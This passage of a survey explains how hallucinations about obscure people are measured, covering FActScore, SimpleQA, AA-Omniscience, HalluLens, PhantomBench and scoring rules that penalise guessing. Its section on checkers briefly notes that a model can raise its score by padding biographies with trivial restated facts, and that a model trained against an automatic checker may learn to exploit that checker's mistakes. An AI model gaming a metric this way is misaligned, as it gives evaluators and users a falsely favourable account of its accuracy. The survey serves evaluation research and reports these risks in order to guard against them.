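By these measures, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least and most viewed Wikipedia pages. "Thinking" means the model writes out intermediate text before answering.

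| Gemini 3 Pro | Least viewed fifth of pages | Most viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from thinking | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

Of 1,000 facts from the least viewed pages, the model would thus fail to encode about 55 and would encode another 347 or so without being able to recall them directly. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For facts they hadn't encoded, thinking produced the right answer at most 20% of the time, which suggests that it mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

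These results probably apply to a minor politician or footballer with a rarely visited Wikipedia page. A frontier model may well have stored that person's birthplace and still give the wrong one, in which case the error isn't a fabrication in the sense used here. The results are much less likely to apply to someone who appears on only one or two ordinary web pages. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in their training data, and Calderon and colleagues describe its facts as relatively prominent. In *Hubble*, a single biography inserted into ordinary web text left almost no measurable trace.

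Smaller models also lack far more of the facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Pythia and LLaMA 2 weren't tested, but their sizes suggest that missing knowledge is a larger part of their problem than it is for GPT-5.

Base models can also answer wrongly even when they give the right answer substantial probability. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Qwen3-4B answered 13% of PopQA questions correctly, while a search for its most likely answers included the right one for 32%. Some of those may be guesses, since a list of several occupations will often contain the right one. The researchers object that training models to say "I don't know" conceals such errors without correcting them. This criticism is fair when the model has the fact, but if it has retained nothing about a person, it should decline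 to answer.

### Why good calibration is not enough

A model that has learned only some of the facts about a person has to select which details to give. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that calibration doesn't ensure it can do this, because calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

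If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand obscure Norwegians the same 14% probability of having been born in Oslo, its probabilities don't distinguish the 140 who were born there from the other 860.

Yona and colleagues simulated a more realistic case, based on Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration results. The simulated model is well calibrated, answers 25% of questions wrongly, and has an AUROC of 0.71 for telling right answers from wrong ones. It can reduce its errors by withholding answers below a confidence threshold, but to get the error rate down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

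On 1,000 questions, the model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. After the confidence threshold is applied, it gives 360 of the right answers and withholds the other 390. If the 5% error rate is a share of all questions, 50 wrong answers remain; if it is a share of the answers given, about 19 do. Many wrong answers have the same confidence as right ones, so any threshold that removes most of the errors also removes many right answers.

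With better discrimination, the model would lose fewer of its correct answers, about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and less than 5% at 0.95 or above. Published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues cite a range of 0.68 to 0.72 for biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, so the simulation is close to the case considered here.

Asking a model to check its own statements has a similar weakness. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a post-trained model, write false sentences by changing one detail in true ones, then tested whether it could detect them. It detected 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned first. For facts about people, the rate was below 40% even with reasoning. Detection was also less reliable for more obscure subjects.

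Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate truth from error perfectly, and propose that models express uncertainty instead of either answering flatly or declining to answer. If repeated samples disagree about where someone was born, for example, the model could write that the person was "possibly born in Bergen." The reader still gets the information and knows to check it, provided the wording reflects the model's uncertainty about that detail.

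How much correct information a model withholds by abstaining also depends on whose biography it is writing. It can decline to write about an invented person such as Ellensvik without withholding any correct facts, and a signal that the name is unfamiliar may be enough for that. For Vollestrand, it would have to include her profession and city of work but leave out her birthplace, which requires a reliable signal for each detail.

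## Checking generated biographies fact by fact

A model's biography of Ragna Vollestrand may get her profession right and her birthplace wrong, and a single verdict on the whole text would not show which statement is wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) therefore check each statement separately in *FActScore*. Ivgi and colleagues used this method, also called FActScore, to check the Pythia biographies.

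### How FActScore works

FActScore measures factual precision, the share of a text's statements that a chosen reference source supports. The automatic version has five steps.

1. Choose people. Min and colleagues took people with Wikipedia pages and sorted them by world region and into five levels of popularity. Popularity was the larger of two numbers, the person's mentions in Wikipedia and the views of their page. Below 100 a person counted as very rare, and from 100,000 as very frequent. Even sampling across the 20 groups gave 183 people.
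2. Generate the biographies. The prompt is "Tell me a bio of [name]", and a set of rules removes responses in which the model declines to answer.
3. Split each biography. A language model breaks every sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
4. Check each fact. A search program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model judges whether they support the fact.
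5. Average the results.

For a biography y, the score is

f(y) = supported atomic facts in y / all atomic facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the people for whom it generated a biography rather than a refusal. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions reasonably well.

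Suppose Vollestrand had a short Wikipedia page. It describes her as a Norwegian geologist, born in Molde in 1962, who works at the University of Bergen and studies landslides. A model writes:

"Ragna Vollestrand (born 1958) is a Norwegian geologist. She was born in Bergen, works at the city's university and studies landslides. She won the Fjord Prize, a science award."

| Atomic fact | Wikipedia page | Label |
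|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1958 | 1962 | Not supported |
| She is Norwegian | Norwegian | Supported |
| She is a geologist | Geologist | Supported |
| She was born in Bergen | Molde | Not supported |
| She works at the University of Bergen | The same | Supported |
| She studies landslides | The same | Supported |
| She won the Fjord Prize | No mention | Not supported |
| The Fjord Prize is a science award | No mention | Irrelevant |

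Human annotators label a statement "irrelevant" if it only elaborates on an unsupported one. Such statements still count towards the total, so this biography scores 4/8, or 50%. Suppose the model's biography of a second person has three supported facts out of four, and the model declines to write about a third person. The refusal is left out, so the model's FActScore is the average of 50% and 75%, which is 62.5%. FActScore gives every biography the same weight, whereas pooling all twelve facts would give 58%.

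### What human checkers found

Min and colleagues first hired freelance fact-checkers to label the biographies by hand, which cost about $4 per biography. When two fact-checkers labeled the same biography, they agreed on about 90% of the labels. All three systems were post-trained, and PerplexityAI could also search the web.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it wrote about | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
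| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Those figures exclude refusals. In the biographies it did write of very obscure people, about five in six statements lacked support. PerplexityAI's score also fell, by half, between the most and least popular people, although a search engine could have found the Wikipedia page for any of them.

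### How accurate the automatic judge is

Min and colleagues then tested four automatic judges against the human labels. The first uses a small LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions to judge whether a fact is true. The second also gives that model the retrieved passages. The third adds another test, which hides each token of the fact in turn and measures how well it can be predicted from the reference text. This judge accepts a fact only if it passes both tests. The fourth uses ChatGPT with the passages.

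| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checkers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA alone | 49.6% | 50.5% | 36.8% |
| LLaMA with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA with passages and token test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

The paper gives an error of less than 2%. For each system, one of the judges comes that close, but which one depends on the system. The LLaMA judge with both tests was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and by 9.9 for PerplexityAI, and a researcher with a new model can't tell in advance whether the error will be small or large.

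An accurate average can also hide many wrong verdicts. If 50 of 100 facts have support, a judge that wrongly rejects ten and wrongly accepts ten will still report 50%. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than the LLaMA judges did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which made the scores too high.

Some of these mistakes resemble those of the models under test. The LLaMA judge accepted the unsupported claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" even with passages to consult, although Wikipedia describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. The token test correctly rejected the claim. Min and colleagues attribute the judge's error to a strong association between the name and the nationality. A model writing biographies with the same association would make the same error, and the judge would accept it.

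### Precision and the number of false claims

Suppose a small model makes 10 claims about a person and gets 4 right, while a larger one makes 30 and gets 15 right. The larger model has higher precision, 50% against 40%, so a reader who picks one of its claims at random is more likely to get a true one. But it also makes 15 false claims instead of 6, so the person described might prefer the smaller model.

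Min and colleagues found GPT-4 and ChatGPT about equally precise on a further 500 people, but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. GPT-4 therefore made roughly 64% more false claims per biography, as well as roughly 64% more true ones.

The distinction helps to reconcile two findings. Min and colleagues found that larger models in a family are more precise, while *From Loops to Oops* reports that bigger Pythia models made more false claims about very rare people. Min and colleagues compared Alpaca, a tuned version of LLaMA, at 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters, and Vicuna, another tuned version, at 7 and 13 billion. The two imaginary models above fit both findings.

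They can even be consistent with the finding that a larger share of the bigger models' statements was false, because Ivgi and colleagues label repetitions separately. If the small model repeats each of its 10 claims once, only 6 of its 20 statements (30%) are labeled hallucinations, compared with 15 of 30 (50%) for the larger model. The larger model still has higher precision among distinct claims.

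Counting can't explain everything, though. Alpaca wrote about 17 facts per biography at every size, so the larger versions' higher precision also meant fewer false claims. The choice of people probably matters more. Min and colleagues averaged over all levels of popularity, and a larger model has learned more about actors and politicians. That extra knowledge helps little when neither the larger nor the smaller model has retained anything about a person, and the larger one may then just write more. Also, all the models in Min and colleagues' size comparison were post-trained, while the Pythia models were not.

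### Changes for a base model

A base model may not treat "Tell me a bio of Ragna Vollestrand" as a request. Researchers therefore either write the opening of the biography, as Ivgi and colleagues did, or put a few finished biographies before the new name (few-shot prompting). Finished examples make the format more reliable, but they also influence how long the generated biography is and how many dates it contains, which affects the number of false claims.

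The text also has to be cut where the biography ends. If a base model continues into somebody else's biography, the checker will count facts about the second person as false statements about the first. Ivgi and colleagues cut the text at the start of a new biography, at headings such as "References" or "Discography", at a line that looked like a title, or at several line breaks in a row. They kept a new line as part of the biography if it began with the person's name or a pronoun. The choice of rule can change the score, because statements late in a text are less accurate than early ones, and a stricter rule removes more of them.

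Researchers also have to fix and report the temperature. Ivgi and colleagues sampled biographies at 0.5, and other researchers have used 1.0 or greedy decoding. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which scores biographies of 50 people from Min and colleagues' collection, specifies greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. It averages over the biographies that contain at least one claim, which also works for models that never formally decline to answer.

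Abstention makes comparisons between base and post-trained models unfair. FActScore leaves out the people a model declines to describe, who are probably the ones it would get most wrong. A base model almost never declines, so its average includes almost everyone. Counting each refusal as zero would lower ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0% and leave InstructGPT's almost unchanged, at 42.3%. But scoring refusals this way is also unfair, because declining is better than inventing a biography, so researchers should report the refusal rate next to the score.

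An earlier test, FactualityPrompts, avoided the problem of instructions by scoring continuations directly. It comes from *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, the paper that proposed reducing randomness within each sentence. Min and colleagues describe its measures as proxies, such as whether the names in a continuation appear in an article on the topic. This check is easy to run and needs no judgement about meaning, but it would pass "Vollestrand was born in Bergen" because her page lists Bergen as the place where she works.

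### Scores for base LLaMA models

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used few-shot prompts to get base versions of LLaMA 2 to write biographies of Min and colleagues' 183 people, then scored the results. They left out the original method's penalty for biographies with fewer than ten facts, and they reported the numbers of right and wrong facts as well as the score.

| Model | Right facts | Wrong facts | FActScore |
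|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, base | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, base | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, tuned on human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, Meta's chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

The larger base model made about as many correct claims as the smaller one and far fewer false ones. So larger base models don't always make more false claims, at least when the prompt contains examples and the biographies cover people at all levels of popularity. Lin and colleagues don't give separate results for the rarest people, for whom the Pythia result might still hold.

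The chat version gave 8 more correct facts per biography than the 70B base model, but also 30 more wrong ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this largely to training that rewards long, detailed answers. About two thirds of the text in the chat version's biographies lacks support.

In a separate experiment, they gave the 7B base model retrieved documents, which raised its score to 55.4%, and then trained a copy of the model on the resulting biographies. That copy scored 35.7% without the documents, slightly worse than a copy trained on the less accurate biographies the base model wrote without them (37.9%). This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar facts increases errors.

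Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten biographies of each of 355 well-known people from the base version of the first LLaMA 7B, with a few-shot prompt and a temperature of 1. They used the samples for training and did not publish a score for the base model itself. The nearest figure is for a copy trained to imitate all of the samples. Its biographies of new people averaged 13.8 right and 12.2 wrong facts, or 56.8% correct. After further training to prefer the more accurate of two samples, it averaged 14.8 right and 3.8 wrong. Wrong facts fell without any loss of right ones, so at least for well-known people, many of the errors did not come from missing knowledge.

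The two papers' results for chat models show how much a FActScore depends on the people chosen. Tian and colleagues measured 74.8% for the 7B chat version of LLaMA 2, while Lin and colleagues measured 33.2% for the 70B version, even though a model ten times as large is unlikely to know less. The papers used different prompts and possibly different versions of the judge, but the scores probably differ mainly because Tian's list contained only well-known people, while Lin's was spread evenly from well-known to very obscure. A FActScore is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the people.

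Tian and colleagues also had people check some of the biographies. The human checkers rated 58.2% of the imitating model's facts as correct, while the automatic judge rated 66.9% as correct. For the improved model, the figures were 84.6% and 92.1%. The automatic judge therefore overstated both models' accuracy by 7 to 9 points, which hardly affects the comparison between them.

### Names from real conversations

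Everyone in FActScore has a Wikipedia page. To find subjects that users ask about, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, extracted names from a million chatbot conversations. They kept 7,919 names of people, companies, places, software and other things, 52% of which had no Wikipedia page. Their reference source for each name was the text of up to ten web pages from a Google search. They had fifteen models write a paragraph about every name and checked the resulting 118,785 texts with a version of FActScore.

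People were among the hardest subjects. Mistral-7B scored 58.9% on people and 84.7% on geographic names. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 88.2% on people and 94.1% on geographic names. All eight models the researchers compared did worse on names without Wikipedia pages than on names with them. Models also did worse on rarer names unless they could search the web. The prompt was a question to an assistant, so these scores are not estimates for base models.

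Zhao and colleagues added a strict score, which gives a text one point if every fact in it is correct and zero if any fact is wrong or the model declines to answer. On the 5,891 names that all of the top five models answered, 95.1% of GPT-4o's facts were supported, but only 39.7% of its texts were free of errors. If errors were independent, that share would be 26%, given about 27 facts per text. Errors therefore seem to cluster in certain texts, presumably those about subjects on which the model has little information.

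The strict score also changed the ranking. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest ordinary score, 93.4%, but it answered for only 73% of the names. On the names that all five models answered, GPT-4o did better by both measures.

### One person checking his own biography

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, is not widely known but can check any claim about his own life. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), he gave post-trained models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements by hand. Of the 33 models in the full results, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

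The errors concerned ordinary details of the academic's biography. GPT-4 gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981. Gemini 3 Pro Preview placed him at McGill University after his doctorate, when he had been at TU Darmstadt. Grok 4 listed honours he never received, and it also listed an interest in photography, which a checker with only web pages could not have ruled out.

A test on a single person can show that a model fabricates and what its fabrications look like, but not how often it fabricates. Monperrus counted errors in one response per model, so a model that writes flawless biographies of half of all comparable researchers would have an even chance of a perfect result. The longest response was also eight times the length of the shortest, which had no errors, and he doesn't report the number of correct claims, so precision can't be calculated. As a researcher, he is better documented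 than most private individuals, because researchers leave many traces online in papers and on university pages. His paper now prints the correct answers, which later models may learn from it.

Monperrus also tested whether language models could do the checking. He gave each model a biography and a list of the false statements he had already found, and asked which of them the biography contained. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of the errors it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Matching text against a list is far easier than judging a new claim, and a model doing only that would miss any fabrication that isn't on the list.

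### What the scores miss for obscure people

FActScore is weakest for people without Wikipedia pages, the group that matters most here. Even its "very rare" people have pages. For somebody without one, no claim would have support, so the score would be zero even if half of the claims were true. *WildHallucinations* accepts other web pages as evidence but excludes every name for which it found no usable page. Monperrus's method works without any page but requires the person's participation.

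Even when a person has a Wikipedia page, a fact missing from it may be true. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had given about rare and very rare people, and found that 3 were correct. One was the title of a memoir that its author's Wikipedia page did not mention. ChatGPT scored 16% on very rare people, but if 10% of its unsupported facts about them were also true, its true precision would be about 24%. With only 30 facts checked, the real share of unsupported facts that are true could plausibly be between 2% and 27%.

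Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the facts that their checker had marked as unsupported in texts about 50 names, and found that 19% of those from GPT-4o and 27% of those from Llama-3-70B were supported. Either the search had missed the relevant passage or the judge had misread it. They didn't review the facts marked as supported, so they didn't measure how often the checker accepted unsupported ones.

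Namesakes cause a different problem. When asked about John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes, and the annotators marked every statement as irrelevant, which is correct if the user meant John Estes. But when two people share a full name, a model may write an accurate biography of the person who has no page and score close to zero. *WildHallucinations* removed names with several meanings, and Monperrus has no known namesakes, so neither test covers this case.

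A model can also raise its score by padding. Zhao and colleagues' checker split one text into facts that included "The University of Cambridge is a university" and counted several restatements of the same point. If the biography of Vollestrand also stated that she is a scientist, has a job and works in Norway, its score would rise from 50% to 64% even though it contained the same errors. Padding can't raise the strict score, but that score would be zero for almost every biography a base model wrote about an obscure person, so it couldn't distinguish a mostly correct biography from a wholly invented one.

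Researchers have since fixed some of these problems. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the method, so others can repeat a measurement with the same judge even if a company withdraws or changes its model. It keeps the three original assumptions, so it still gives a trivial fact the same weight as a birthplace. *Mask-DPO* (2025) reports the numbers of correct and incorrect facts as well as the proportion, so readers can see when a longer biography contains more errors. It used one automatic checker to select training data for Llama 3.1 8B and another, FActScore, to score the model's biographies, because a model trained against a checker may learn to exploit that checker's mistakes. Scores from the same checker would then rise even if the biographies were no more accurate.

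## Short questions, invented names and credit for not answering

A question such as "In what city was Ragna Vollestrand born?" has one short answer, so a program can compare a model's reply with an answer key instead of checking dozens of claims. The score depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose and on how they grade a wrong answer compared with no answer.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

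In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, one of the most widely used tests of false statements by language models. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through the digestive system, but a model may repeat the old tale that they grow into watermelons in your stomach.

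A base model can take this test without writing anything. Each question comes with fixed lists of true and false answers, and a program computes the probability the model gives to each one as a continuation. This is called likelihood scoring. The score is

score = P(true answers) / (P(true answers) + P(false answers))

where each P is the total for one list. If the true answers have a total probability of 0.02 and the false ones 0.06, the score is 25%. The remaining 0.92, which covers everything else the model might write, doesn't count.

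The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Lin, Hilton and Evans explain that larger models fit the training text better, including its misconceptions. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form.

No popular belief places Vollestrand's birth in Oslo, so a model that writes "Oslo" is inventing the birthplace rather than repeating a common falsehood. A model could answer all 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly and still invent a birthplace for every obscure person it is asked about. Bang and colleagues similarly class TruthfulQA as a test of factuality rather than hallucination, since the errors it detects come from human falsehoods that the model has absorbed.

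The finding that larger models are less truthful does not carry over to obscure people, because it concerns misconceptions that models learn too well, whereas models learn too little about rare names. The evidence on size is also mixed for obscure people. Larger Pythia models invented a greater variety of answers, but the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model made fewer false claims per biography than the 7-billion-parameter one.

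### SimpleQA and PersonQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) is closer to the problem of rare facts. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with a single answer that should not change over time. The writers kept only questions for which at least one of several GPT-4 responses was wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary questions.

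A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA has no single hallucination rate. It reports the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the harmonic mean of the two, F. With c correct and i incorrect answers to N questions,

F = 2c / (N + c + i)

F gives only a little credit for abstaining. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises F on average whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. GPT-4o had an F of about 38% in 2024, so a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right would have raised its F on average.

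In 2025 Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions. They removed duplicates and questions with unreliable answers, and balanced the topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score at the time, 55.6%.

PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, is the only one of these devoted to people. It asks about publicly available facts. OpenAI reported the following results in its 2025 system card for the o3 and o4-mini models.

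| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct ones and more false ones. The card doesn't give a formula for the hallucination rate, and the figures would fit wrong answers as a share of either all questions or only those attempted. OpenAI hasn't published the questions, so outsiders can't tell how obscure the people are.

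### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources, tried them on models from several developers to make sure they were hard enough, and revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract law case by adding the court and the year.

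The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not answered (a). Two of the resulting measures are

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model can learn many more facts without improving its rate. Gemini 3 Pro had the best net score when it came out in November 2025, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

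Before that release, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

The current version, v1.1, launched in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, because the company removed those that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Fable 5.1 answers 22% wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon has the higher net score despite its lower accuracy because it is much more likely to decline to answer than to give a wrong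 answer.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro's 88% is inexact because the questions changed. But removing easy questions should have little effect on a rate that excludes correct answers, so most of the improvement is probably real. Leaked questions are also an unlikely explanation, because scores on published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

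These results show that a post-trained model can learn to decline difficult professional questions. The test covers only professional and academic knowledge, so we can't tell from it whether the model would also decline to give a private person's birthplace.

### One set of answers, three error rates

Bang and colleagues' benchmark, HalluLens, includes a short-answer test called PreciseWikiQA. For each run, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, so the model being tested can't have memorised the questions. The pages are drawn equally from ten difficulty levels, which are based on how central each page is in a network of linked pages. Scores varied little between runs.

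The test measures wrong answers as a share of the questions the model attempted. The table also expresses the same errors in two other ways, calculated from the published results. The last row uses Artificial Analysis's formula.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9% | 32% | 53% |
| Refused | 83% | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 8% | 12% | 43% |
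| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 48% | 27% | 45% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 9% | 17% | 91% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks safest in two of the three error rows because it gives very few answers, but nearly half of the answers it does give are wrong. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator and the refusal rate.

Most models were wrong more often on the harder questions they attempted, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama had a fairly steady error rate at every level of difficulty. It may have been declining the questions it was most likely to get wrong, which a model would need to do to avoid inventing facts about obscure people.

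### Names that refer to nothing

A test with invented names needs no answer key, because any reply that treats the name as real is false. HalluLens uses two sets of invented names. For the first, Bang and colleagues recombined parts of real names into 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. For the second, language models made up 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, and the researchers searched the web to confirm that none of them existed. The false acceptance rate is the share of names a model treats as real.

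Averaged over both sets, the rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the others. One possible reason for the difference is that a recombined name, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, has the form and parts of a real one. An unfamiliar personal name usually does too, so the higher figure may be the better estimate for names of people.

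Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale, with 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented names of events, works and places, 62,411 in total. A program made the terms by swapping words or parts of words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It made the names by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". The researchers then searched Dolma, a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, for each term and name in four capitalisation styles and discarded any that appeared.

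The hallucination rate is the share of replies that don't abstain. It was 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning, and the gap was much wider for some models that reason before answering. GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, failed to abstain on 5% of the invented names when asked whether they existed and on 80% when asked about a place.

Larger models were not consistently better or worse at abstaining. When asked for the place, Qwen 3 failed to abstain on 33% of the names at 1.7 billion parameters, 16% at 14 billion and 43% at 32 billion. Among the Llama models, the rate rose from 4% at 8 billion to 36% at 70 billion.

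### Can invented names stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen propose PhantomBench as a stand-in for rare real concepts, mainly because models' abstention rates on its invented concepts and on rare ones were strongly correlated. The models also abstained on both in similar ways, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for context. When they abstained on common concepts, their answers more often treated the concept as real but the question as not applicable to it.

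The correlation is good evidence that a model which abstains often on invented concepts will also abstain often on rare ones. The two rates could still differ, because a constant gap between them wouldn't change the correlation. The 64 combinations also come from only eight models, so they aren't independent.

Abstaining is always right for an invented name, but for a rare one the model may be able to give part of the answer. A model that abstained on every question would get a perfect PhantomBench score, and the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones. PhantomBench can therefore indicate how readily a model abstains on rare concepts, but not how accurate its answers about them are.

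These results are even harder to extend to obscure people. PhantomBench contains no people, and Jung and Gonen removed them from one of their sources. Invented personal names would also be harder to verify. A phrase missing from a huge corpus is unlikely to be an established scientific term, but somebody called Halvor Ellensvik could exist without ever appearing in it. Human raters found the invented names of events and works less specific than rare real ones, but found no such difference for terms. All the models had been post-trained, so none of the rates applies to a base model.

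*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real subjects and scores recognition separately from details. Each model must write a 200-word overview of a person or thing that includes three specific facts, such as occupation, place of birth and children. A program first compares the reply with a description of the subject. If they differ too much, it records a failure to recognise the subject, and otherwise it checks the three facts. In principle, this separates a model that cannot identify Vollestrand from one that correctly describes her as a geologist but invents her birthplace. However, the recognition check agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, and a reply of "Norwegian scientist", based only on the name, might pass it.

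### What a wrong answer should cost

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined worked this way. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

They propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is q can expect

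q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. At 0.9, it costs 9. At 0.75, the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2, which would correspond to a target of two thirds.

Suppose two models are asked 1,000 questions about where little-known people were born. Both can answer 400 correctly without guessing, and a guess at any of the other 600 has a 10% chance of being right. On those 600, one model always guesses and the other answers "I don't know".

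| Measure | Guessing model | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / no answer | 460 / 540 / 0 | 400 / 0 / 600 |
| Accuracy | 46% | 40% |
| Error rate (wrong answers out of all questions) | 54% | 0% |
| SimpleQA's F | 46% | 57% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% | 0% |
| Points per 100 questions at t = 0.1 | 40 | 40 |
| Points per 100 questions at t = 0.5 | −8 | 40 |
| Points per 100 questions at t = 0.75 | −116 | 40 |
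| Points per 100 questions at t = 0.9 | −440 | 40 |

The guessing model has higher accuracy, even though it has learned no more facts than the abstaining model. Under the rule with target t, the two models tie at t = 0.1, which is the chance that a guess is right, and the abstaining model scores higher at any target above that. AA-Omniscience's net score uses the same rule with t = 0.5, but its prompt doesn't state the target.

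Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, the model should again answer only when its chance of being right is above t. *KGHaluBench* gives an abstention one of the three available points, which implicitly sets the threshold at about 33%.

Penalties and partial credit both have precedents. Several school and university entrance exams have deducted points for wrong answers, as have earlier hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues' main changes are to state the target in the prompt and to apply the rule to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. They argue that developers have to guess how cautious a model should be when the penalty is unstated, whereas a single model could do best at every stated target. Researchers could then vary the target t and check whether the model's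 error rate changes accordingly.

### Objections to the rule

A model that never answers scores zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in their original comparison. They add that this hardly matters in practice, because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. It matters more at high targets. At t = 0.9, a model that answers everything and is right 85% of the time scores −50 per 100 questions, far below the zero for never answering. Scores under this rule should therefore be reported with the accuracy and the attempt rate.

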